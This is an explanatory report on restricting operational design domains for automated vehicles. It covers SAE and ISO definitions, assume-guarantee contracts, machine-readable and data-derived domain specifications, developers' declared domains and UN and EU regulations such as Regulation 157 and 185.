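# Restricting operational design domains to make environment models tractable

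## What are an operational design domain, an environment model and a contract?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers design an autonomous system to work, such as places, road types, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. Proving that such a system is safe requires assumptions about its surroundings. A narrow domain makes the proof easier because it limits what the surroundings can do, so the assumptions are easier to write down and reason from. Most of the experience with restricting domains for this purpose comes from automated driving, with some from rail and aviation.

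A driverless shuttle that carries staff between two buildings on a private site might follow one fenced road, by day, at no more than 20 km/h. Its designers don't need to model oncoming lorries, motorway merges, cyclists who overtake on the inside, or the effect of headlights on cameras at night. At that speed the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres in a second, so it doesn't need to respond yet to events a few hundred metres ahead. The designers still have to describe the brakes, the gradient, a wet surface, and any animal or person who gets past the fence. EasyMile's *Solving Mobility Pain Points on Private Sites With Level 4 Autonomy* argues that closed sites are easier to map, that the operator can fix nearly all routes in advance, and that tighter control over other vehicles and their speeds leaves far fewer rare, complex situations. This is a shuttle maker's sales argument, but airport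 people movers have run without drivers on enclosed courses for decades. ISO (2021) has a standard for low-speed driverless vehicles on predefined routes, and its scope lists requirements for the ODD first.

### Where the definition comes from

The usual definition comes from the J3016 taxonomy of SAE International, a standards body for the automotive and aerospace industries. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". All the conditions have to hold at once, so a feature designed for motorways in dry weather is outside its ODD on a wet motorway.

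An almost identical idea appears in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), guidance from the road safety agency of the US Department of Transportation. NHTSA asked manufacturers to document the road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions in which each automated system should operate safely, along with any other constraints. France's transport ministry, in DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), treats the American text as the source of SAE's definition, but the two bodies were probably drafting at the same time. The department released its policy on 20 September 2016, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, and took its levels of automation from SAE. The revised edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*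 (2016) came out ten days later. SAE's first edition, of 2014, had used the vaguer term "driving mode". The wording may change again, since ISO has marked the joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

### The domain, the world around it, and the present moment

SAE's definition does not explain what an "operating condition" is or relate the ODD to the larger set of conditions from which designers select it. Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, tries to do both in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starting with the larger set.

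These definitions start from a list of the attributes of the surroundings that matter and the values each can take. In Shakeri's example, the attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of pedestrians (true or false). The *operational domain* is the set of all combinations of values, six in this example. In a real deployment, it is the set of conditions the vehicle can actually meet there, whether or not anyone designed it for them. The *ODD* is a subset of the operational domain. If the designers allow only motorways without pedestrians, the ODD contains one of the six combinations. The *current operational domain* is the single combination of values that holds around the vehicle now.

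Speed complicates the example, because it can take infinitely many values and nobody can list the permitted combinations one by one. Designers therefore write a specification, a finite set of statements joined by "and": the road type is motorway, pedestrians are absent, speed is below 60 km/h. The ODD is whatever satisfies all of them. Checking whether a vehicle is inside its domain then means evaluating the specification on the current operational domain, and the vehicle is inside exactly when the result is "true". (Shakeri's prose version of the example permits speeds up to 60 km/h, while the formula demands less than 60, which rather supports the case for formulas.)

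Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification leaves out may take any value. If the specification doesn't mention smoke, for example, the domain includes smoke. This is awkward for safety proofs, because each omission makes the domain larger, and designers who forgot about smoke are the least likely to have modelled it. The next section describes how standards and developers list attributes so that fewer are forgotten.

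### Environment models and contracts

An environment model is a mathematical description of everything outside the system that can affect it, including other agents. It can be very small. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) give an example with two cars, one behind the other, on a single-lane highway. For the car behind, the environment is the car in front, and three rules describe it. In each 0.1-second step, its position changes by its speed times the step, its speed changes by its acceleration times the step, and its acceleration never exceeds 9.8 m/s² in either direction. The model contains no third car, pedestrian or junction, so it might be adequate for a single-lane highway but would soon be false on a city street.

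A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behaviour that must hold whenever the assumption does. Sharf and colleagues define it formally as a pair (D, Ω). D is the set of input signals that the designer assumes can occur, here all the ways the leading car may move. Ω is the set of acceptable pairs of input and output, here those in which the follower stays at least two seconds behind. A component satisfies the contract if, for every input in D and every output it can produce in response, the pair lies in Ω. The contract requires nothing for inputs outside D, so a follower that hits a leader braking at 12 m/s², which is outside D, does not violate it.

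Sharf and colleagues use induction to prove that their follower satisfies the contract. They show that the headway is sufficient at the start, and that if it is sufficient at one step, it is sufficient at the next. They check each claim by solving a linear optimisation problem for the largest possible violation. The maxima are 0 and −0.2, and since neither is positive, no violation exists.

Substituting the follower's control law into the headway inequality confirms the second number by hand. Every position and speed cancels, which leaves a spare margin of 2 s × 0.1 s × 1 m/s², or 0.2 metres, whatever the leader does. The follower's equations put no limit on its own acceleration, so the proof also assumes that the engine and brakes deliver whatever the control law demands. That premise is part of the model of the car, not the contract's assumption about the leader. It would be false on ice,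 so a domain that excludes ice would protect it.

Contracts are useful mainly because they compose. Suppose a radar feeds a brake controller. The radar's contract guarantees a distance reading within half a metre, provided that rain stays below some intensity. The controller's contract assumes a reading within one metre and guarantees a safe gap. In light rain, the radar's reading is accurate to within half a metre, which satisfies the controller's assumption, so the gap is safe. Sharf and colleagues prove that this works for any two components in a row. The combined contract assumes only what the first component needs from outside, plus the condition that everything the first component's guarantee permits is acceptable to the second. Engineers can then verify each part alone and replace the radar without redoing the proof about the brakes.

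At the head of the chain, though, stands the assumption about rain. No component guarantees that. The ODD has to supply it.

The same definitions show why a smaller domain can only help the proof. Satisfaction is a claim about every input in D, so if some inputs are removed, a component that passed before still passes, and one that failed because of those inputs may now pass too. Hawkins applies this idea in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers from the University of York, which says that a developer who cannot show sufficient safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further.

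### Three premises

A theorem about a model is one thing and a safe vehicle another. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step between them as an implication: if the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for this system in this environment, then the real system has the property. Without the second condition the guarantee remains a fact about mathematics. The ODD enters as a way of securing that condition in advance, for a whole class of situations, so that nobody has to re-examine the world at every moment. The strategy then rests on three premises:

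1. The guarantee has a proof under the assumptions.
2. The assumptions hold everywhere in the domain.
3. The system stays in the domain.

The argument has three steps. The current operational domain always lies in the ODD, so the assumptions are true, and so the guarantee holds. The shuttle on its fenced road illustrates why each step is necessary. Suppose its developers have proved that it never hits anyone, assuming that nothing enters the road faster than walking pace and that the surface is either dry or wet.

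The proof itself may be wrong. For example, it may use the braking distance for a dry road throughout. If a pedestrian then steps out inside the fence at walking pace on a wet morning, as the model allows, the shuttle stops too late.

The proof may also be correct while an assumption is false in part of the domain. For example, a van might come through a delivery gate in the fence at 30 km/h. The ODD does not exclude the van, but the environment model omits it. The road, hour, weather and shuttle's speed all match the specification, so a monitor that compares current conditions with the ODD raises no alarm. This failure is the hardest of the three to notice from inside the vehicle. Hawkins warns of it, writing that important conditions missing from the ODD may escape the assurance process and lead to unanticipated hazards.

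Finally, the proof may be valid and its assumptions may hold throughout the domain, but the shuttle may no longer be in that domain, for example because it snows or a storm brings the fence down. The theorem is still true, but it applies only inside the domain, so it no longer covers the shuttle. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* applies the same rule to agents built on language models.

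In any of these cases, the shuttle might still avoid a crash, either because it has more braking capacity than it needs or by luck. But the argument is no longer a reason to expect it to be safe.

In practice none of the three premises is certain, so the argument can only bound the probability that the guarantee fails. For a given trip, let p₁ be the probability that the guarantee fails although the assumptions hold, p₂ the probability that an assumption fails inside the domain, and p₃ the probability that the vehicle leaves the domain. The guarantee then fails with probability at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Proof effort reduces only p₁. A theorem that brings p₁ to zero is of little use if p₂ is one in a hundred, and p₂ is hard to estimate because it depends on things the model leaves out.

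Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions, supporting 321 guarantees, from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and seldom stated those about neural networks. The survey excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. That is a sensible requirement for the second premise too, since nobody can confirm an assumption throughout a domain if nobody could observe it failing. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that developers record their key assumptions about how a vehicle interacts with the open world not only in the ODD but also in a specification of behaviour and a list of required competencies.

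### A published argument of this shape

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) lays out a safety argument with the same structure. Its top goal, G1, is that the automated driving system is acceptably safe to operate. Eight further goals support G1, and several of these are divided again, for a total of twenty goals. Safety is defined by a quantitative risk norm, which sets how often each kind of loss event, from near-accident to fatal crash, may occur. The system has to meet those frequencies statistically.

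Two of the goals correspond closely to the second and third premises. G8 is that the models are valid within the ODD. These models include the vehicle's model of its situation, models of exposure (how often adverse events occur) and models of interaction with other road users. To support G8, Gyllenhammar and colleagues ask that the models correspond to the current ODD, that data from operation continually confirm or reject them, and that developers re-evaluate them whenever the ODD changes. The data collection works at the level of the fleet and the development cycle, so it could reveal a delivery gate after some weeks of service but would not stop the shuttle in front of the first van. They describe the safety implications of continuous collection as an open research gap.

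G9 is that the system remains within its ODD during operation. The vehicle needs triggers that detect an approaching exit. It must then either hand control to a human driver who is ready for it or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. Gyllenhammar and colleagues concede that the triggers will sometimes fail to predict an exit. They say the residual risk should shrink as evidence accumulates but will always be present, which means that p₃, as used above, never reaches zero.

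The first premise has only a loose counterpart. Where a contract would have a theorem, this argument has goals about statistical behaviour: the situation model is accurate and its uncertainty estimates are reliable, the constraints on driving keep losses within the norm, and the vehicle acts accordingly. This choice is deliberate, because Gyllenhammar and colleagues see formal methods as one part of the solution. Worst-case assumptions can make a vehicle perform poorly, and assuming that other road users follow the rules can make it unsafe. The second objection concerns the fit between assumptions and domain, so it also applies to a statistical interaction model if its data come from better-behaved traffic than the vehicle will meet.

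The argument is also a fragment, as its title indicates. It contains goals and the links between them, but not the evidence needed to show that any actual vehicle meets those goals. It also leaves for future work how to frame some of the goals as contracts.

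## How do standards and developers write a domain down?

Designers who write an ODD from scratch will forget things, and under the permissive assumption everything they forget becomes part of the domain. Standards bodies therefore publish lists of attributes to work from. BSI, the British standards body, issued one in 2020 as PAS 1883. ISO (2023) used the PAS 1883 taxonomy in the international standard ISO 34503 and added rules for writing the definition. ISO 34503 is mainly for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may need a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within their domain. A Level 5 system would drive everywhere, so it would have no domain boundary to define.

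### A tree of attributes

The ISO list has three main branches. *Scenery* covers whatever stays in place: zones, the drivable area, junctions, and permanent or temporary structures. A traffic light counts as scenery because it stays in place even though its colour changes. *Environmental conditions* are weather, particulates in the air, illumination, and connectivity, which is included because some vehicles rely on a data link. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

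Each branch divides further. The drivable area, for example, has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface. Writers choose how much detail to include. A city council buying a shuttle service might specify only the type of road, while the manufacturer needs lane widths and gradients for its safety argument.

The tree works as a checklist, so a designer who reaches the heading for particulates will probably think of smoke. But ISO concedes that no practical definition will cover every attribute or occurrence where the vehicle operates. The safety researchers Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik have listed many factors that such definitions tend to omit.

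ISO is less clear about whether the ODD covers all the conditions a vehicle can meet. It says in one place that real conditions will often extend beyond the ODD, and in another that one can generally expect the ODD to contain them. This matters for the third premise, that the system stays in its domain. If the ODD contains everything the vehicle can meet, the vehicle can't leave it. Otherwise the vehicle will leave it at times, and needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it does.

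### Making the definition machine-readable

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* that taxonomies such as ISO's typically rely on natural language. A regulator can read that, but a program can't use it to sort thousands of test scenarios by whether they fall inside the domain. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, tries to solve this problem with a standard called OpenODD, and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). The standard consists of a data model and rules for writing it as YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), as a table, or in a language that test engineers already use for driving scenarios.

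ASAM's concept paper for the standard sets out what such a language needs. Quantities need units, and vague terms need definitions. "Heavy rain", for example, might mean more than 5 mm an hour, in drops more than 1 mm across. Every situation must also count as either inside or outside the domain, even if the conditions themselves are uncertain.

Designers also have to choose a default for attributes that a definition doesn't mention. In permissive mode, which Shakeri assumes, these attributes may take any value. In restrictive mode they may take none, so a blank definition permits nothing. ASAM illustrates the risk of permissive mode with lane width. A definition that omits it would include lanes 1.5 metres wide, which an ordinary car is unlikely to manage.

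Restrictive mode is better for a safety proof because forgetting something makes the domain smaller. But it only helps with attributes in the taxonomy. If the taxonomy has no entry for delivery gates, designers can't exclude them in either mode. ASAM therefore calls a definition complete only relative to the taxonomy it uses.

Software can catch simpler mistakes. Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so typing 28 instead of 2.8 produces an error. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the designer must choose one.

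### A small domain, worked through

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML definitions into formulas for a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The paper's example is a parking assistant. Roughly paraphrased, its domain allows it to operate where the parking area is more than 12 metres long and on a curve, except where the surface has puddles or snow and the location is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane.

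| Attribute | Condition in the ODD | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| Length | more than 12 m | 13 m |
| On a curve | yes | yes |
| Surface | puddle or snow excluded, if the location is also bad | snow |
| Location | shoulder or own lane excluded, if the surface is also bad | shoulder |

As a formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the domain is:

(length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ own lane))

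With the current values, the first bracket is true. The surface and location are both bad, so the exclusion is also true and its negation is false. The whole formula is therefore false, and the vehicle is outside its domain. The solver, Z3, returns "unsatisfiable", meaning no assignment of values satisfies both the ODD and the current conditions.

Writing the formula out removes an ambiguity. A reader skimming the prose could easily conclude that snow always rules out parking, but the formula permits parking in snow as long as the location is acceptable.

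A solver is useful before deployment for finding contradictions in a definition that may have a thousand conditions. If one condition requires a speed above 50 km/h and another requires a speed below 30 km/h, no situation satisfies the formula, and the solver reports this. Checking four known values doesn't require a solver.

Missing values need more care. Suppose the vehicle can't determine its location, so the current conditions include only the length, the curve and the snow. Z3 can then make the formula true by choosing a location the ODD allows, and report "satisfiable" even though the vehicle may be on the shoulder. This result shows only that the vehicle could be inside its domain, which isn't enough for a safety argument. The engineer should instead ask the solver for a situation that fits the current conditions and violates the ODD. If none exists, the vehicle is inside its domain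 whatever the missing value is.

Rafie and colleagues ran the tool on the parking example and on confidential material from a carmaker, and report that it worked on both. They wrote 145 unit tests, each comparing a translation with the expected text. They also timed the tool on 10 to 5,000 situations, against one domain with 6 variables and another with 1,000, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results are decent evidence about the translation and its speed, but the tool takes the current conditions as given. If a camera mistakes snow for wet tarmac, the solver will give the answer for wet tarmac.

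### Deriving the domain from data

Writing limits by hand works when somebody knows them, but for complex systems often nobody does, because the attributes depend on one another in ways that are hard to state. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) start from recorded situations instead in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

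Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped function, αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new situation x, it combines the values of all N functions:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If x lies near two recorded points, whose bells have values of 0.6 and 0.5 at x, and far from all the others, then α(x) is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some recorded situations and decide what share of valid ones they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have examples that must stay outside, the method shrinks the most influential bells until all those examples score low enough.

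Christensen and colleagues tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose domain they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. More than 99% of the test situations that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recorded situations, the method recognised only 59% of the valid test situations for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal, because large parts of the domain contained no recorded states. Wrongly excluding valid situations reduces the system's availability rather than its safety.

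The method also handles holes in the domain. In one test, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the data and measured how often situations from that region were wrongly classified as inside the domain. The rate was 55% for a convex hull, the tightest envelope without dents around all the points, and 4% for their method. Their method's rate fell to about 0.6% when they supplied points from the region as counterexamples.

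The method assumes that the recorded situations belong in the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects where data are dense, so a dangerous situation stays inside if it occurs in the records. They haven't tested what happens when conditions change between recording and use. The region is also awkward to reason from. An engineer can put "acceleration below 9.8 m/s²" into a proof by hand, as in the example of the two cars, but not a sum of 622,110 bell-shaped functions.

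### Attaching probabilities

A list of permitted conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, which can matter a great deal when testing a learned component. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who stays inside the domain will measure an accuracy of 94% with pictures of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with pictures of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy should be 90.7%.

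Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into classes and giving each class a probability. For automatic trains, a class might be a short, tightly curved stretch of regional line with a signal close by. Nobody could maintain a table of probabilities for every combination of attribute values, so modellers specify only how often each attribute takes each value and how some attributes affect others, such as summer usually being warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the joint distribution, and testers draw cases from it at random.

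They can then calculate when to stop. To estimate a failure rate to within a margin d, they need at least (z/d)² × p̂ cases, where p̂ is the measured failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If one case in a thousand fails and the margin is half that rate, they need about 15,400 cases. If one in a million fails and the margin is again half the rate, they need about 15.4 million, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the approach with simulation.

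Unlike a plain list, this gives testers a justified stopping point. It assumes that the list of attributes is complete, that the probabilities are about right, and that all cases within a class are equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock admits that modellers can hardly achieve the last of these systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose a system misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in a hundred million. If the two groups are equally large, it misses about one person in a hundred million overall and meets a requirement set at that level. Wiesbrock would have testers check each group separately. The same problem arises for any rare part of a domain. A contract must hold for every input its assumption allows, however rare. A probabilistic domain supports claims about frequency,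 so it suits a statistical safety argument like the one by Gyllenhammar and colleagues better than it suits a theorem.

### What developers declare

Companies publish domain descriptions that are much shorter than the taxonomy would allow. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* and BMWBlog give the limits of a Level 3 feature for the 7 Series, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives the limits of Mercedes's rival feature in the United States. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for Texas, and Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), written for California, give the limits for driverless vehicles.

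| System | Roads | Speed | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | motorway traffic jams; no roadworks or toll plazas | up to 60 km/h | no rain, no wintry conditions below 3°C |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (US) | certain highway sections in California and Nevada | up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | clear daylight |
| Nuro, driverless | surface streets in the Houston area | up to 45 mph (72 km/h) | day and night; light rain, light to moderate fog; no snow or ice |
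| Waymo, driverless | all road types in a mapped area | all speed limits | day and night; all rain and fog; no widespread snow or ice on the road |

The two features with the narrowest domains have not sold well, and customers seem reluctant to pay for a car that drives itself only in dry traffic jams. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW, following Mercedes, left its feature out of the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series. BMWBlog attributes BMW's decision to weak demand for the option, which cost €5,110 in Germany, while TechSpot cites mounting costs and limited usability in the case of Mercedes. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

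Apart from the limits of its map, Waymo's wide domain firmly excludes only snow and ice. That exclusion is imprecise because "widespread" has no number attached, so two engineers could disagree about whether a given road qualifies. Waymo also reserves the right to tighten its limits for particular times, places or weather, so the domain in force on a given day may be smaller than the declared one. The California statement may not describe the company's limits elsewhere. Waymo also offers driverless rides in Denver, where snowfall averages about 56 inches (1.4 metres) a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

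Developers can also test against a declared domain. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the tests cover, and recommends testing outside it too. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) describes Nuro's version, in which the company can generate a synthetic scene from a description in ordinary language where the tests leave a gap. Nuro also measures how ready its system's behaviour is for specific ODDs before it approves driverless operation.

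Developers cannot cover every combination of attributes. Twenty attributes with four values each already give about 1.1 trillion combinations, so developers have to choose which ones matter. Synthetic scenes help with combinations that are rare on the road, such as fog at a junction at night, provided the scenes resemble what the sensors would record.

### The behaviour of other road users

All four published domains cover place, speed, light and weather. Designers can specify these with a unit or a line on a map, and another engineer can check them. Only BMW's domain limits what other road users may do, by requiring a traffic jam.

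The ASAM and ISO standards make the same distinction between an ODD and a scenario. An ODD can specify which kinds of road users are present, how dense the traffic is and how fast it moves. A description that adds what those road users do is a scenario. An ODD can therefore include the assumption about rain that the radar and brake controller depended on, but it has no obvious place for the limit on the leading car's braking that the proof about the two cars needed.

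In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe tries to include behaviour by defining the ODD as a set of scenarios. Every other vehicle has a motion model, which consists of the space it may occupy, the speeds it may reach and the paths it may follow. This is closer to the environment model a proof needs, but Rabe designed it for checking training data and has not yet evaluated it on the standard driving datasets. The motion models also don't describe how one driver responds to another, for example by slowing down to let somebody merge.

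Designers also have to remove combinations that make no sense, but they can easily remove too much. Rabe's example of a combination to remove is a car crossing a two-lane highway. A driver making an illegal U-turn does cross the highway, on a road where the weather, speed limit and road type all match the ODD.

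## What do regulators require of the domain?

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's help. It sets the domain in which these systems may operate. It also sets some of the behaviour that manufacturers may expect from other road users, which is hard to include in an ODD. Newer rules let the manufacturer choose the domain, but the manufacturer must justify it to an authority and then monitor the vehicles in use.

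### A domain fixed by law

Regulation 157 was the UN's first rule for an automated driving system. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to its treaty record (United Nations, 2020). Drivers may activate the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic and nobody can cut across. The original text also capped the speed at 60 km/h.

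The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) raises the speed cap to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself when the driver fails to take over, for example to reach the hard shoulder. BMW's Level 3 feature kept to the old cap, and Mercedes has been working towards the new one.

Manufacturers still set some of the domain's limits. Each declares a maximum speed based on how far ahead its sensors can reliably recognise a target, and the system has to drop below that speed in bad weather or on tight bends. The system must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage.

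When the car approaches the end of its domain, the system prompts the driver to take over. The reason may be foreseeable, such as a motorway exit, or unexpected, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a storm. If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually ends in a stop. The manufacturer demonstrates all this to a technical service, whose approval checks include an audit of the safety concept, track tests and drives on public roads.

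For encounters with other road users, the regulation has much the same form as a contract.

| Encounter | What the other road user may do | What the system must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | brake as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too close | no collision |
| Slower car cuts in | move across visibly for at least 0.72 s, at a constant speed, leaving a minimum time to collision | no collision |
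| Pedestrian crosses | walk at up to 5 km/h, in plain view | no collision at up to 60 km/h; above that, only measures to reduce the risk |
| Car comes up from behind, beyond sensor range, during a lane change | drive 30 km/h above the limit, but no faster than 160 km/h | the other car need not brake harder than 3 m/s² |

The row about pedestrians is odd because the domain excludes them. The drafters evidently did not fully trust that boundary, and people do walk on motorways after breakdowns. But the firm requirement to avoid them applies only up to 60 km/h, so raising the speed cap added speeds at which the car need not always avoid a pedestrian.

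### The cut-in rule

The time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. Regulation 157 measures it when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. From then on, the system must avoid a crash if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Multiplying both sides by v turns this into a distance: the gap must exceed v²/12 + 0.35v, in metres. The first term is the distance needed to lose the closing speed at 6 m/s², and the second is the distance by which the gap closes in 0.35 seconds before braking begins.

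Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The closing speed is 5.56 m/s, so the threshold is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The system has to avoid the crash if the other driver leaves 5 metres, but this clause doesn't require it to if the driver leaves only 4.

The formula describes what other drivers may do, but it also includes a braking figure that depends on the road surface. On a road slippery enough to halve braking to 3 m/s², the car in the example would need 7.1 metres. The clause makes no exception for slippery roads, so the manufacturer has to make the car slow down in time or keep it off them. The proof about the two cars relied on the same premise about grip.

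The specific clauses don't cover some common behaviour. Suppose a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead and then brakes hard. The cut-in clause doesn't apply, because the intruding car has not kept its speed. The clause about a braking car ahead doesn't apply either, because the cut-in has reduced the gap below the minimum following distance, which is 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. Only general duties apply, such as the duty not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

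Regulation 157 goes further than a contract would. It acknowledges that the system may not avoid every collision in other conditions, but still forbids it to switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy in them. This helps protect the people in the car, though no theorem about the cut-in clause covers this requirement.

The lane-change rule makes a more doubtful assumption. If the sensors detect nobody behind in the next lane, the system must assume a car is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the automated car is doing 130 km/h, the assumed car closes at up to 8.3 m/s. It closes the gap by 3.3 metres in the 0.4 seconds before its driver brakes, then by another 11.6 metres while slowing at 3 m/s² to match the automated car's speed. It must still be at least one second behind, which is 36.1 metres, so the sensors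 need to detect cars about 51 metres back.

On an unrestricted stretch of German autobahn, a driver may approach from behind at 200 km/h. The same calculation then gives a required rear vision of 107 metres, so a system with 51 metres could comply with the rule and still force that driver to brake much harder. Both the road and the weather would be within the domain. The regulation also depends on the driver behind reacting less than half a second after the car crosses the line.

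### A domain declared by the manufacturer

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two broader rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, neither of which is limited to one kind of road. There are two because they fall under different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement, while the global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should begin to incorporate all or part of a global regulation into national law, or give its reasons in writing if it can't.

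Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

The main change is in the kind of evidence required. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the working group described the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer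 declares the ODD and the safety case has to hold for it, so a narrower ODD reduces the range of conditions the safety case must cover.

UN News reported that manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. The automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After launch, manufacturers must record safety-relevant data and report on performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report both "critical" and "significant" occurrences, so that regulators learn from events on the road.

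The rules did not come with a common vocabulary for the ODD. In May 2026 the working group listed a taxonomy for describing it among the matters that the original texts had not addressed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. ISO 34503 already offers one. Without an agreed taxonomy, two manufacturers can describe the same stretch of road in different terms, and an authority will struggle to see what either has left out. An accompanying draft guidance document covers how to define an ODD but creates no new obligations. It could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

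The rules on leaving the domain also need more work. They use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. A British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists ODD exits among the reasons for entering that state, along with collisions, faults and failed handovers. It raises open questions about how to define the state, how to assess its risks and what duties remain once the vehicle is in it. It also gives three options for what one class of features should record after an ODD exit. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have separately proposed that a vehicle without enough time for a handover should go straight to its fallback.

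Another British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. Such gaps are common in a new rule, and the drafters can fix them. Until they do, two approval authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence on the same point.

Many countries can rely on one authority's check. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The UK's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore admit a vehicle whose safety case its own experts have never examined.

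### The European Union's version

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles. Its original wording allows only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a predefined route between two fixed points, and parking in predefined car parks. Within a permitted use, the manufacturer sets the ODD's conditions and boundaries.

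This produces two boundaries, because approval of a vehicle does not give it access to the roads. Member states can still regulate where and how such vehicles operate, and they do not have to designate any area or route, so a manufacturer could have an approved shuttle but nowhere to run it.

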